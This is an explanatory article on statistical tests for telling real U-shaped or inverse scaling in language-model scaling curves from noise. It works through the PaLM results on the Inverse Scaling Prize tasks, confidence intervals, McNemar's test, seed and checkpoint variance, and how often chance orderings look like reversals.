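# Statistical methods for detecting reversals and breaks in model scaling curves

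## Scaling curves, reversals and breaks

A scaling curve plots AI models' performance on a task against their size, or against the amount of data or computation used to train them. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which learn to predict the next fragment of a text (a token) and which people use to answer questions or write code. Bigger models usually do better, and the improvement is so regular that researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to the results of small models and use them to forecast the performance of large ones. On some tasks, however, performance falls as models grow, falls and then recovers, or improves at one rate and then at another. Anyone forecasting from such a curve has to decide whether the change in direction or slope is a real effect of scaling or the result of a few noisy measurements. Statisticians and econometricians have tests for problems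 of this kind, though mostly for data series much longer than scaling curves.

### Axes, families and the shortage of points

The vertical axis shows the score. This may be accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, or loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct text a lower probability. Better models have higher accuracy and lower loss. The horizontal axis shows scale: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. As a rule of thumb, compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) use this estimate for the models they collect in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. By this estimate, a model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training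 tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or 2,530 zettaFLOPs. The scale axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

The choice of axis matters. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) plot results against compute because it tracks language-model performance better than parameter count does. They also warn that comparing different developers' models on that axis can mislead, since developers differ in how much data they use per parameter.

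A scaling curve requires several models that differ in scale and in as little else as possible. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) define a scaled model family as models that differ only in their numbers of parameters and training tokens. Released families are looser. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models that read images as well as text, and point out in *On the Limits of Scale* that sizes released under one name may differ in training data, image-processing components or later fine-tuning. Here, "model family" has the looser sense of models of different sizes released under one name and trained by broadly the same recipe, such as Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B (B for billion parameters).

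Scaling curves have few points because each point requires training a whole model. Most researchers cannot afford to train their own series, as Ruan and colleagues note, and open models come at only three to five scales. The shortage is worst at the top of the curve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so the largest model in a family is the one that the fewest people could train a second time.

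McKenzie and colleagues had between four model sizes per family (GPT-3, Chinchilla) and nine (OPT). Newer families have no more sizes than these, and the four that Saxena and colleagues tested have two, three, six and eight. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used seven sizes of Qwen2.5 but only four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. Studies that train small models specifically to fit a scaling law can have more data points. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that, among papers that gave a number, fits used between four and several hundred points, mostly under fifty.

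### The shapes

Take four models, equally spaced on the logarithmic axis, and read off their accuracies in percent from the smallest to the largest.

| Shape | Example | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | 40, 50, 60, 70 | Performance improves over the whole range |
| Inverse scaling | 70, 60, 50, 40 | Performance worsens over the whole range |
| U-shaped scaling | 60, 45, 40, 55 | Performance falls, then rises |
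| Inverted-U scaling | 40, 55, 60, 45 | Performance rises, then falls |
| Level shift | 40, 42, 62, 64 | A sudden jump, with the same slope of 2 points a step on either side |
| Change of slope | 40, 42, 52, 62 | A gain of 2 points a step gives way to 10 points a step |

The names describe performance, so a loss that rises with scale is inverse scaling. U-shaped and inverted-U curves contain a reversal, and the scale at which the direction changes is the turning point. A break is the wider notion: any place where the level or slope of a trend changes, whether or not the direction does. (Trends over calendar time, such as the pace of AI progress, can break too.)

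With so few points, the shapes are easy to confuse. Suppose the models in a family, from smallest to largest, score 60, 62, 42 and 44. The scores rise slightly, shift down to a lower level, then rise slightly again. Someone who had only the three largest models would see 62, 42 and 44 and call the curve U-shaped.

The definition of a U also leaves open whether the curve must return to its starting value. In the example above, the curve starts at 60 and recovers only to 55. Some readers would require a full recovery, and this disagreement comes up in the case used as the running example.

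### The Inverse Scaling Prize and the PaLM results

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Contestants submitted a set of test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored on it. The organisers required at least 300 questions and recommended about 1,000. They based these figures on how clearly GPT-3 showed ordinary positive scaling on an existing word-prediction test. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but they did not calculate how small a fall in performance 300 questions can detect.

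Contestants could query GPT-3 while writing their questions, so they could tune a task to its quirks, knowingly or not. To guard against this, the organisers also tested the entries on models that contestants could not access: a series from Anthropic, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Crowd workers answered a sample of questions from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds (50 and then 49), of which 11 won third prizes and none won a second or grand prize. To be accepted, a task had to show an approximately steady fall in performance with scale on the public models and some inverse scaling on the private ones, so the 11 winning tasks were selected partly for their falling curves.

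McKenzie and colleagues group the winning tasks by the suspected cause of inverse scaling. In four tasks, the prompt conflicts with something the model learned in training. The model must repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes (Resisting Correction), end a famous quotation with the wrong word (Memo Trap), use a symbol in a new sense, such as π for 462 (Redefine), or copy or capitalise a sentence containing a command without obeying the command (Prompt Injection). In Modus Tollens, the model must judge whether "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P" is valid. They attribute inverse scaling on this task to imitation of human errors.

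Four other tasks pair the intended task with an easier one. Negation QA (NeQA) inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions. Sig Figs requires rounding to significant figures and offers rounding to decimal places as the wrong answer. Into the Unknown requires the model to choose which of two facts would help answer a question, when one only repeats information already in the prompt. Pattern Matching Suppression requires the model to break a repeating pattern. The last two tasks include correct but misleading worked examples in the prompt. Hindsight Neglect requires the model to judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which the wise bets always won. Repetitive Algebra shows a series of problems with the same answer as the final question, then one with a different answer.

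Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's larger PaLM family on all eleven tasks. They used the contest's prompts and scoring, which counts the option a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. PaLM 540B took about 2,530 zettaFLOPs to train, compared with 563 for Chinchilla 70B, which used the most training compute of any model in the contest. With PaLM added, Wei and colleagues labelled six tasks U-shaped, four inverse and one positive. The table combines their results for the default prompts with the number of questions McKenzie and colleagues give for each task. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where they are losses and lower is better.

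| Task | Questions | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Wei and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | 300 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 936 | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 1,236 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 20,897 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 315 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
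| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | 1,428 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 1,824 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 1,244 | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 1,000 | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

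The peer-reviewed version, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, has the same default-prompt rows and labels.

The 8B, 62B and 540B models come from the original PaLM work and were each trained on 780 billion tokens. The 1B model was added to these, using the same training protocol but only 40 billion tokens. Going from 1B to 8B therefore multiplies the parameters by 8 and the compute by about 150, while each later step multiplies both by 8 or 9. That first gap could hide a reversal. On Prompt Injection, for instance, McKenzie and colleagues found an inverted U across the other model families, with performance peaking near 1 zettaFLOP. The two smallest PaLM models are at 0.24 and 37 zettaFLOPs, so the PaLM results could not show a peak there.

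The labels are also open to question. Wei and colleagues define a U as a fall followed by a rise, without stating how large the rise must be. Of the four tasks they call inverse, only Redefine gets worse at every step. Into the Unknown ends with a gain of 0.7 points, Pattern Matching Suppression ends with a gain of 0.1, and the loss on Prompt Injection improves from 2.2 to 1.7. Negation QA, labelled U-shaped, starts with a rise. McKenzie and colleagues object to the U label on Negation QA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction because the larger PaLM models still do worse on them than small ones. The same is true of Modus Tollens. Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect are the only two tasks labelled U-shaped where the largest model beats the smallest. These comparisons do not formally test the eleven labels.

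A single data point can change how a scaling curve is classified. An early version of the paper counted two U-shaped tasks among the four first-round winners instead of three, because Wei had accidentally swapped the 62B scores of Hindsight Neglect and Negation QA. Repeating that swap in the table gives Negation QA scores of 43.7, 46.3, 44.8 and 40.0, with no recovery at the end.

### Why a curve might turn

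Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation that they call speculative and did not test. They propose that each task contains a true task and an easier "distractor task", and that doing the distractor well means failing the true one. In this account, small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, so they score below the small models. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the true task. In Negation QA, the distractor task is to answer the question with the "not" left out. A model that can classify a beagle as a dog but fails to process the negation gives a wrong answer with confidence.

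This explanation fits some tasks in the table better than others. Accuracy on Negation QA, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect starts within ten points of the 50% expected from guessing between two options, then falls, then rises. But the 1B model scored 92.6% on Resisting Correction and 100% on Modus Tollens, which is too high for random guessing. McKenzie and colleagues note that the correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model can score near 100% or near zero on that task merely by favouring one word.

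Other studies have found that the shape of the curve depends on how the task is examined. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single task, Negation QA, can show inverse, U-shaped or positive scaling. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. Performance on hard questions followed a U, while performance on easy ones followed an inverted U and then improved steadily. The two patterns cancelled out for a while, which kept the overall curve flat.

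### Three questions that are easy to run together

One question is whether either of the actual 62B and 540B models, as trained, is better than the other at questions of this sort. More test questions make the answer more certain, and two models are enough for the comparison. For example, on Jigsaw, a visual puzzle task with 150 questions, Saxena and colleagues found that Molmo 2 4B scored 79.3% and Molmo 2 8B scored 58.7%.

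*Does the curve change direction?* Detecting a turn takes at least three model sizes, and Molmo 2 has only those two. The claim is also broader, because it concerns what the recipe produces at each scale, and any single model is one draw from what the recipe might have produced. Choshen and colleagues cite differences of up to 3.5% between models of the same architecture that differ only in their random starting point. Accounting for that variation requires more models, since adding test questions does not reduce it.

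Even a perfectly measured reversal does not show whether the new trend will continue at larger scale. Someone with only the Gopher and Chinchilla results would have predicted further decline on several Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, but PaLM's performance rose. A curve can also turn more than once. McKenzie and colleagues tracked performance on Resisting Correction while Anthropic's models trained, and the largest model showed a U and then an inverted U within a single run. The distractor hypothesis, if true, would give some reason to expect recovery on certain tasks, but no way to predict the scale at which it would begin.

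Non-monotonic curves still appear in current models. Saxena and colleagues found 171 combinations of model family and subtask in which at least one larger model scored lower than a smaller one. In 87% of those combinations, accuracy both rose and fell as model size increased.

### Standard error, null hypothesis and p-value

A test score is an estimate. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result and notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. The standard error measures that noise as, roughly, the typical distance between a model's score on these questions and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar ones. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage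 points for a model that solves half of the 164 problems in the programming test HumanEval.

On the 300 questions of Negation QA, PaLM 62B scored 29.0% and PaLM 540B scored 40.0%, with standard errors of 2.6 and 2.8 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 3.9 points. Wei and colleagues' table includes no standard errors. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers report them for both single scores and differences between models.

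A null hypothesis is the explanation that a test is meant to rule out. Here, the null hypothesis is that the two models are equally good at this kind of question and the 11-point gap arose by chance from which 300 questions were asked. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the calculation hold. *The ASA Statement on p values*, published by the American Statistical Association in 2016, describes the p-value as an indication of how incompatible the data are with all of these assumptions, including the null hypothesis.

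For Negation QA, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors and the p-value is roughly 0.004. For Into the Unknown, the final gain of 0.7 points has a standard error of 1.6, so the p-value is about 0.66. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Neither number is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and 0.66 does not establish that the two models are equal. The calculations are also a little crude because they ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions, which a paired comparison would use. The 0.004 also applies only to these two trained models and does not account for variation between training runs. If Google trained the 62B model again from a different random start and it scored 38%, the recovery on Negation QA would shrink to 2 points.

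## Measuring the noise at each model size

PaLM 62B's score on Negation QA could have been different with a second training run, another set of 300 questions, a reworded prompt, or a copy of the model saved slightly earlier in training. On tests where the model's answers are sampled at random, the score could also change from one sample to the next. Error bars on a scaling curve should account for all of these sources of noise, but they usually account only for the choice of questions.

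### The questions sampled

Each question scores 1 or 0. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, the score on one random question has variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent questions has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the binomial standard error, the formula given earlier. We used it to calculate the standard errors of 2.6 points for PaLM 62B on Negation QA and 2.8 points for PaLM 540B.

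A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which gives 23.9% to 34.1% for the 62B model and 34.5% to 45.5% for the 540B model. Treating the two scores as independent gives the 11-point rise a standard error of 3.9 points and an interval of 3.4 to 18.6 points.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The Sig Figs task has 20,897 questions, so the standard error of the 62B model's 26.8% score is only 0.3 percentage points.

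The formula fails near 0% and 100%. PaLM 8B got none of the 1,236 Modus Tollens questions right, so the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. The "rule of three" works better there. After no successes in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.24%.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions built from the same template or passage may not be. If 300 questions come in groups of three, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles and an error of 2.6 points becomes 3.7. Calculating the error from the variation between groups corrects for this.

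### Comparing two models on the same questions

All the PaLM models answered the same 300 questions. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, every model's score goes up, and this shared increase cancels out of the difference between two scores. A paired comparison accounts for this cancellation, which the unpaired formula leaves out, so the paired comparison usually has a smaller error.

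Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, with these results:

| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | 50 | 3 |
| Smaller model wrong | 12 | 35 |

The smaller model scores 53% and the larger one 62%. If we treat the scores as independent, the 9-point difference has a standard error of 7.0 points and a p-value of about 0.20.

McNemar's exact test drops the 85 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong, because they carry no information about which model is better. On the 15 remaining (discordant) questions, the larger model was right on 12 and the smaller on 3. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on a discordant question, so the chance that the larger model is right on 12 or more of the 15 is (455 + 105 + 15 + 1)/32,768, or 0.018. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results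 in favor of the smaller model gives a p-value of 0.035.

The paired standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where b and c are the same two discordant counts. In the example, it is 3.8 points.

The overall scores on Negation QA give only a range for the discordant counts. PaLM 62B got 87 questions right and PaLM 540B got 120. If the 540B model got everything right that the 62B model did, the counts are 33 and 0, and the standard error of the rise is 1.8 points. If the models had no correct answers in common, the counts are 120 and 87, the standard error is 4.8 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.026. The rise is therefore significant at the 0.05 level whatever the overlap, though this accounts only for noise from the choice of questions.

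The no-overlap case also shows that pairing can widen the error, which might happen on this task. If the 62B model tends to answer as if the word "not" were absent, it will fail the questions whose underlying fact it has learned, and those may be the questions the 540B model gets right.

### Decoding and prompt wording

Decoding is the procedure that turns a language model's token probabilities into an answer. Because Wei and colleagues always took the most probable answer option, decoding adds no random noise to the Negation QA curve. The decoding method does matter for generated text, as in their experiments where the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

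When software draws tokens at random, each question has its own probability of a right answer. Suppose this probability is 20% for half of the questions and 80% for the other half. With 300 random questions and one answer to each, the standard error is 2.9 points, the same as the binomial formula gives for a score of 50%. The formula already includes the decoding noise, so adding it separately would count it twice. Ten answers per question would reduce the error to 1.9 points. More repeats could never reduce it below 1.7 points, because the mix of easy and hard questions would still vary from sample to sample.

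Measuring the noise from prompt wording takes several equivalent prompts, with every model size tested on each. For the shape of the curve, what counts is how much the difference between sizes varies from prompt to prompt. A wording that raises both PaLM scores by 3 points leaves the recovery at 11 points, while one that raises only the 62B score cuts it to 8. (Adding a worked example to the prompt is a larger change, with systematic effects that need their own checks.)

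### The checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and usually test only the last one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined how much the choice of checkpoint affects scores, using 30 benchmarks and 465 models (375 according to the abstract). On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores at the 1B size spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Scores on some benchmarks with little sampling error, such as the yes/no test BoolQ, still varied a good deal between checkpoints.

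Averaging scores over late checkpoints helps somewhat. When Heineman and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the small models' averaged scores instead of their final scores, the prediction for a 13B model improved on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

The choice of checkpoint can reverse a finding. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial symbol sequences improves a language model. They compared models with and without the warm-up in 12 combinations of model size and training data, using both the final checkpoint and an average over six checkpoints. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in all 12 combinations for the average of ten ordinary benchmarks, but disagreed in six for BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.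 In one of those six, the final checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points and the average showed a loss of 0.3. The six checkpoints span the second half of training, so some of the change in scores between them may be real learning. Even so, a reversal of 2 or 3 points on a test like BLiMP is weak evidence if it comes from one checkpoint per model.

### The training seed

The seed is the number that sets a model's random starting values and the order of its training data. Measuring seed variance requires training the same model several times with different seeds, which few groups can afford at large sizes.

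*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. At 1B, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points of accuracy for some text collections on most tasks. All three runs were completed only at 1B. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stopped after 25% of the planned compute, so the study cannot properly show how the seed variance of finished models changes with size.

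Scores averaged over many tasks vary less between seeds than scores on single tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained one 3B configuration with three seeds. The average over ten benchmarks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while BLiMP accuracy ranged from 79.7 to 81.3. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, trained a 400M model with five seeds on each of two datasets. Their score averages 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and its standard deviation was about 0.004. The spread of these averages is not a safe guide to the noise on a single task like Negation QA.

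Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found much larger variation, though in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) rather than training from scratch. They fine-tuned a 35B Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between versions of their training data. They then ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had been trying to explain from single runs.

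Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. If that figure is a 95% margin, as such figures usually are, the standard error is 1.7 points and the seed standard deviation, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. The 4.4 is a very imprecise estimate because it comes from only three runs, and they give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Assuming the true value is 4.4, they calculate that a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference would require about 11 seeds per configuration, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

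Heineman and colleagues tested whether noise between the last checkpoints of one run could stand in for noise between runs, since it takes less compute to measure. They trained ten 1B models that differed only in their starting values and ten that differed only in data order. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with the variation between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. Late checkpoints can therefore show which tasks are likely to have high seed variance. The two quantities can still differ in size, so someone who uses checkpoint noise as an error bar has to find the conversion factor.

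### When runs fall into two clusters

A standard deviation is a good summary when runs scatter evenly around an average, but on some tasks they don't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models with hundreds of seeds at each size on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any seen in training. At many sizes the runs split into one group that had learned to handle the longer numbers and another that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose fairly gradually. A curve drawn from one run per size could still jump if one run came from the failing group and the next from the successful one.

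Zhao and colleagues also tested real language models. To avoid the expense of full training, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 0.5B models formed two clusters, one near 0% accuracy, made up of models that had failed to learn the answer format, and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B models all scored around 25% or higher. Because all-or-nothing scoring can create artificial clusters, the researchers also measured loss, and the clusters remained.

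Full training runs at small sizes give similar evidence. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from Pythia, an open model family, could continue a repeated sequence of digits, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. At the smaller sizes some seeds never learned to, while at 160M and 410M all ten did. Each check used a single prompt with one right answer, so a model could only pass or fail. The useful finding is that the seed determined whether a small model passed. The ten successes out of ten at each of the larger sizes are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

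Clusters like these can produce a U by chance. Suppose failed runs on a task score 30% and successful runs score 60% at every model size. If the probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 over four sizes, the expected score rises steadily from 42% to 51%. With one run per size, the probability that the smallest and largest models succeed while at least one of the middle two fails is 0.4 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.20, so about one curve in five would dip by 30 points and recover even though the expected score rises at every step.

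An ordinary error bar is misleading here. When the probability of success is 0.5, the average is 45%, a score that no run gets, and the standard deviation is 15 points. Three seeds would all land in the same cluster a quarter of the time, and the variance across seeds would then seem to be almost zero. Plotting every run and reporting how many succeeded at each size is better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that an occasional failure of this kind is behind their score of 68.7, but three runs are too few to tell.

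Averaging over many seeds removes dips caused by chance, but some U-shaped curves remain. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size where average accuracy fell as models grew. The share of successful runs also fell in those ranges, but average accuracy among the successful runs did not. Such a reversal is real in that larger models from the recipe do worse on average, but it does not mean that a successful large model is less capable than a successful small one.

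### Adding the variances

If the sources of noise are independent, their variances add:

SE² = SE²(questions) + σ²(decoding) + σ²(prompt) + σ²(checkpoint) + σ²(seed)

Here SE is the standard error of one point on the curve, and each σ is a standard deviation in the score. Because the terms are squared, the largest one contributes most to SE. A sampling error of 1 point and a seed standard deviation of 4 combine to 4.1, so writing more questions would barely reduce SE.

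Some measurements include more than one noise term. With one randomly drawn answer per question, the binomial error already includes the decoding noise, as above. Scores from the final checkpoints of several seeds already differ partly because of checkpoint noise, so adding a separate checkpoint term would count that noise twice. The question and seed terms also overlap a little, because retraining changes which questions a model gets right. Adding both in full makes the error bar slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

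Averaging over R training runs at one size reduces the seed term to σ²(seed)/R. The questions term shrinks much less because every run is evaluated on the same questions. The variance of the difference between two sizes is the paired variance from the questions plus the seed term for each size.

### When there is only one run per size

Most published scaling curves have one run at each size, so seed variance can't be estimated from them. One option is to use an estimate from smaller models, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured seed variance only at 400M to save money. Their best dataset at 2.8B scored 0.318 and the runner-up scored 0.307, with one run each. If the seed variance is the same at 2.8B, the standard error of that gap is about 0.005 from seeds alone and the p-value is about 0.06, so the evidence that the best dataset beats the runner-up is suggestive but not conclusive.

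A borrowed standard deviation should come from the same task and a similar recipe, and it is itself uncertain. If it was estimated from five runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Seed variance also looks tiny at sizes where every run fails, and it can grow abruptly once some runs begin to succeed. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, two clusters of runs appeared as soon as the models were just large enough to learn the task, so a small variance borrowed from below that size would be badly wrong above it.

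The alternative is to calculate how much seed variance would overturn the finding. For Negation QA, the table starts from the unpaired sampling error of 3.9 points and adds the same seed standard deviation to both the 62B and 540B scores.

| Assumed seed standard deviation (points) | Standard error of the 11-point rise (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
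| 3 | 5.7 | 0.055 |
| 4.4 | 7.3 | 0.13 |

The rise stops being significant at the 0.05 level when the seed standard deviation reaches about 2.9 points. In general, the threshold for a difference D with sampling error SE is √(((D/1.96)² − SE²)/2). The threshold for Negation QA could range from 2.1 to 3.8 points, depending on how much the two models' correct answers overlap.

The rise would survive the 2 points that Magnusson and colleagues give as the upper end at 1B, but only just if the overlap is unfavourable. It would not survive the 4.4 points from the Greek fine-tuning runs. Neither number comes from PaLM or from a task with a built-in distractor, so the recovery is well supported for the two models that Google trained and uncertain for the recipe. (Whether the whole curve is a U also depends on the fall before it, which needs a separate test.)

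A larger reversal can remain significant despite more variation between seeds. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM's score rose from 44.8% to 88.3% between the same two sizes, and the seed standard deviation would have to be about 15 points to make that rise insignificant. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to be so large, but the standard deviation would be 15 points if runs were equally likely to land in either of two clusters 30 points apart.

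## What three to six model sizes can show

If model size has no effect on a task, every model in the family has the same true score, and the measured scores differ only because of noise. The plotted curve will still go up or down at each step, and with few sizes it will often look U-shaped.

### How often noise draws a U

Each of the n measured scores gets a rank from 1 (lowest) to n (highest). If the true curve is flat, and the noise is independent, equally large at every model size and never produces ties, all n! orderings of the ranks are equally likely.

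A U-shaped ordering of n scores falls to the lowest score and then rises. Each of the other n − 1 scores can go to the left or right of the lowest, and these choices determine the whole order, so there are 2^(n−1) possible arrangements. Two of them put all the other scores on one side, giving a steady rise or a steady fall. The remaining 2^(n−1) − 2 orderings are U-shaped.

| Sizes | Possible orderings | U-shaped orderings | Chance of a U | Chance of a steady fall | Chance of at least one reversal |
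|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 4% | 92% |
| 5 | 120 | 14 | 12% | 0.8% | 98% |
| 6 | 720 | 30 | 4% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An inverted U is exactly as likely as a U. The full list for four sizes is short enough to check by hand. Each number in it gives the ranks in order from the smallest model to the largest.

| Shape | Orderings |
|---|---|
| Steady rise | 1234 |
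| Steady fall | 4321 |
| U | 2134, 3124, 4123, 3214, 4213, 4312 |
| Inverted U | 3421, 2431, 1432, 2341, 1342, 1243 |
| Rise, fall, rise | 1324, 1423, 2314, 2413, 3412 |
| Fall, rise, fall | 4231, 4132, 3241, 3142, 2143 |

PaLM's curve for Negation QA, which Wei and colleagues label U-shaped, has the order 3412 and so turns twice.

Reversals of some kind are so common by chance that counting them is uninformative. Saxena and colleagues flagged 171 combinations of model family and subtask for inverse scaling, and 87% of them had curves that both rose and fell. About 20 of the 171 come from Molmo 2, which has only two sizes and so cannot show a reversal. Nearly all the others did reverse, but Qwen3-VL has six sizes and InternVL3.5 has eight, and at least 99.7% of random orderings of six or eight values contain a reversal. The 87% is therefore no evidence that the curves are U-shaped.

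### A plateau looks like a U half the time

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize chose tasks on which performance fell, so the right comparison for a U-shaped curve is a curve that falls and then levels off, not a flat one.

Suppose the true scores, from the smallest model to the largest, are 60, 45, 40 and 40, and the noise is too small to change the direction of the first two steps. The two largest models are equally good, so the last step is as likely to go up as down. Anyone who treats every rise as real will therefore call the curve U-shaped half the time and inverse scaling the other half.

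The odds are the same if the plateau starts one size earlier, with true scores of 60, 40, 40 and 40. The last three measured scores can come in six orders, of which three make a U, one makes a steady fall and two make a curve that turns twice. Adding a fifth size, with the last four level, lowers the chance of a U to 7 in 24, or 29%.

Noise can make the measured score rise even when the plateau still slopes slightly downward. If the true score falls by 1 point at the last step, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the measured score will rise 39% of the time.

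Requiring a minimum rise prevents most plateaus from being mistaken for reversals. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points at each size, the difference between two sizes has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a plateau produces a rise of more than 5.8 points only 5% of the time. PaLM's gain of 43.5 points on Hindsight Neglect is far above that threshold, while its final gain of 0.7 points on Into the Unknown is typical of a plateau.

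### What counts as one observation

If the claim is about scale, the standard deviation in that calculation has to include the variation between training runs. Four models, each trained once, then provide only four observations, no matter how many questions they answer.

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting related measurements as independent ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation run that records a million data packets but is only one experimental unit. It recommends counting observations at the level where the experimental conditions are independently "re-rolled". For a scaling curve, that level is the training run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows this rule by treating checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

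Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show how much the distinction can matter. They fine-tuned a 7B model to pick which of three statements matched an image, using 2,000, 2,348, 2,600 or 3,000 training examples. With one run at each size, accuracy on 1,000 test items was 95.1%, 96.1%, 96.5% and 96.0%, an inverted U peaking at 2,600 examples. The 1.0-point gain from 2,000 to 2,348 examples was statistically significant, with a question-level interval of 0.1 to 2.0 points.

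They then retrained the model at all four sizes with three new seeds. The average accuracies were 96.0%, 96.0%, 95.9% and 95.9%, and the best size differed from seed to seed. Three seeds per size can rule out only large effects, as they acknowledge, but nothing remained of the original curve. (Interruptions during the original run with 3,000 examples had also disturbed the order of its training data, so that point was doubtful anyway.)

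Runs at different model sizes are not paired just because they share a seed number. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting values a seed generates have no meaningful relation between models of different sizes. On their counting task, connecting the runs that shared a seed number gave a sudden jump for one seed and a nearly straight line for another.

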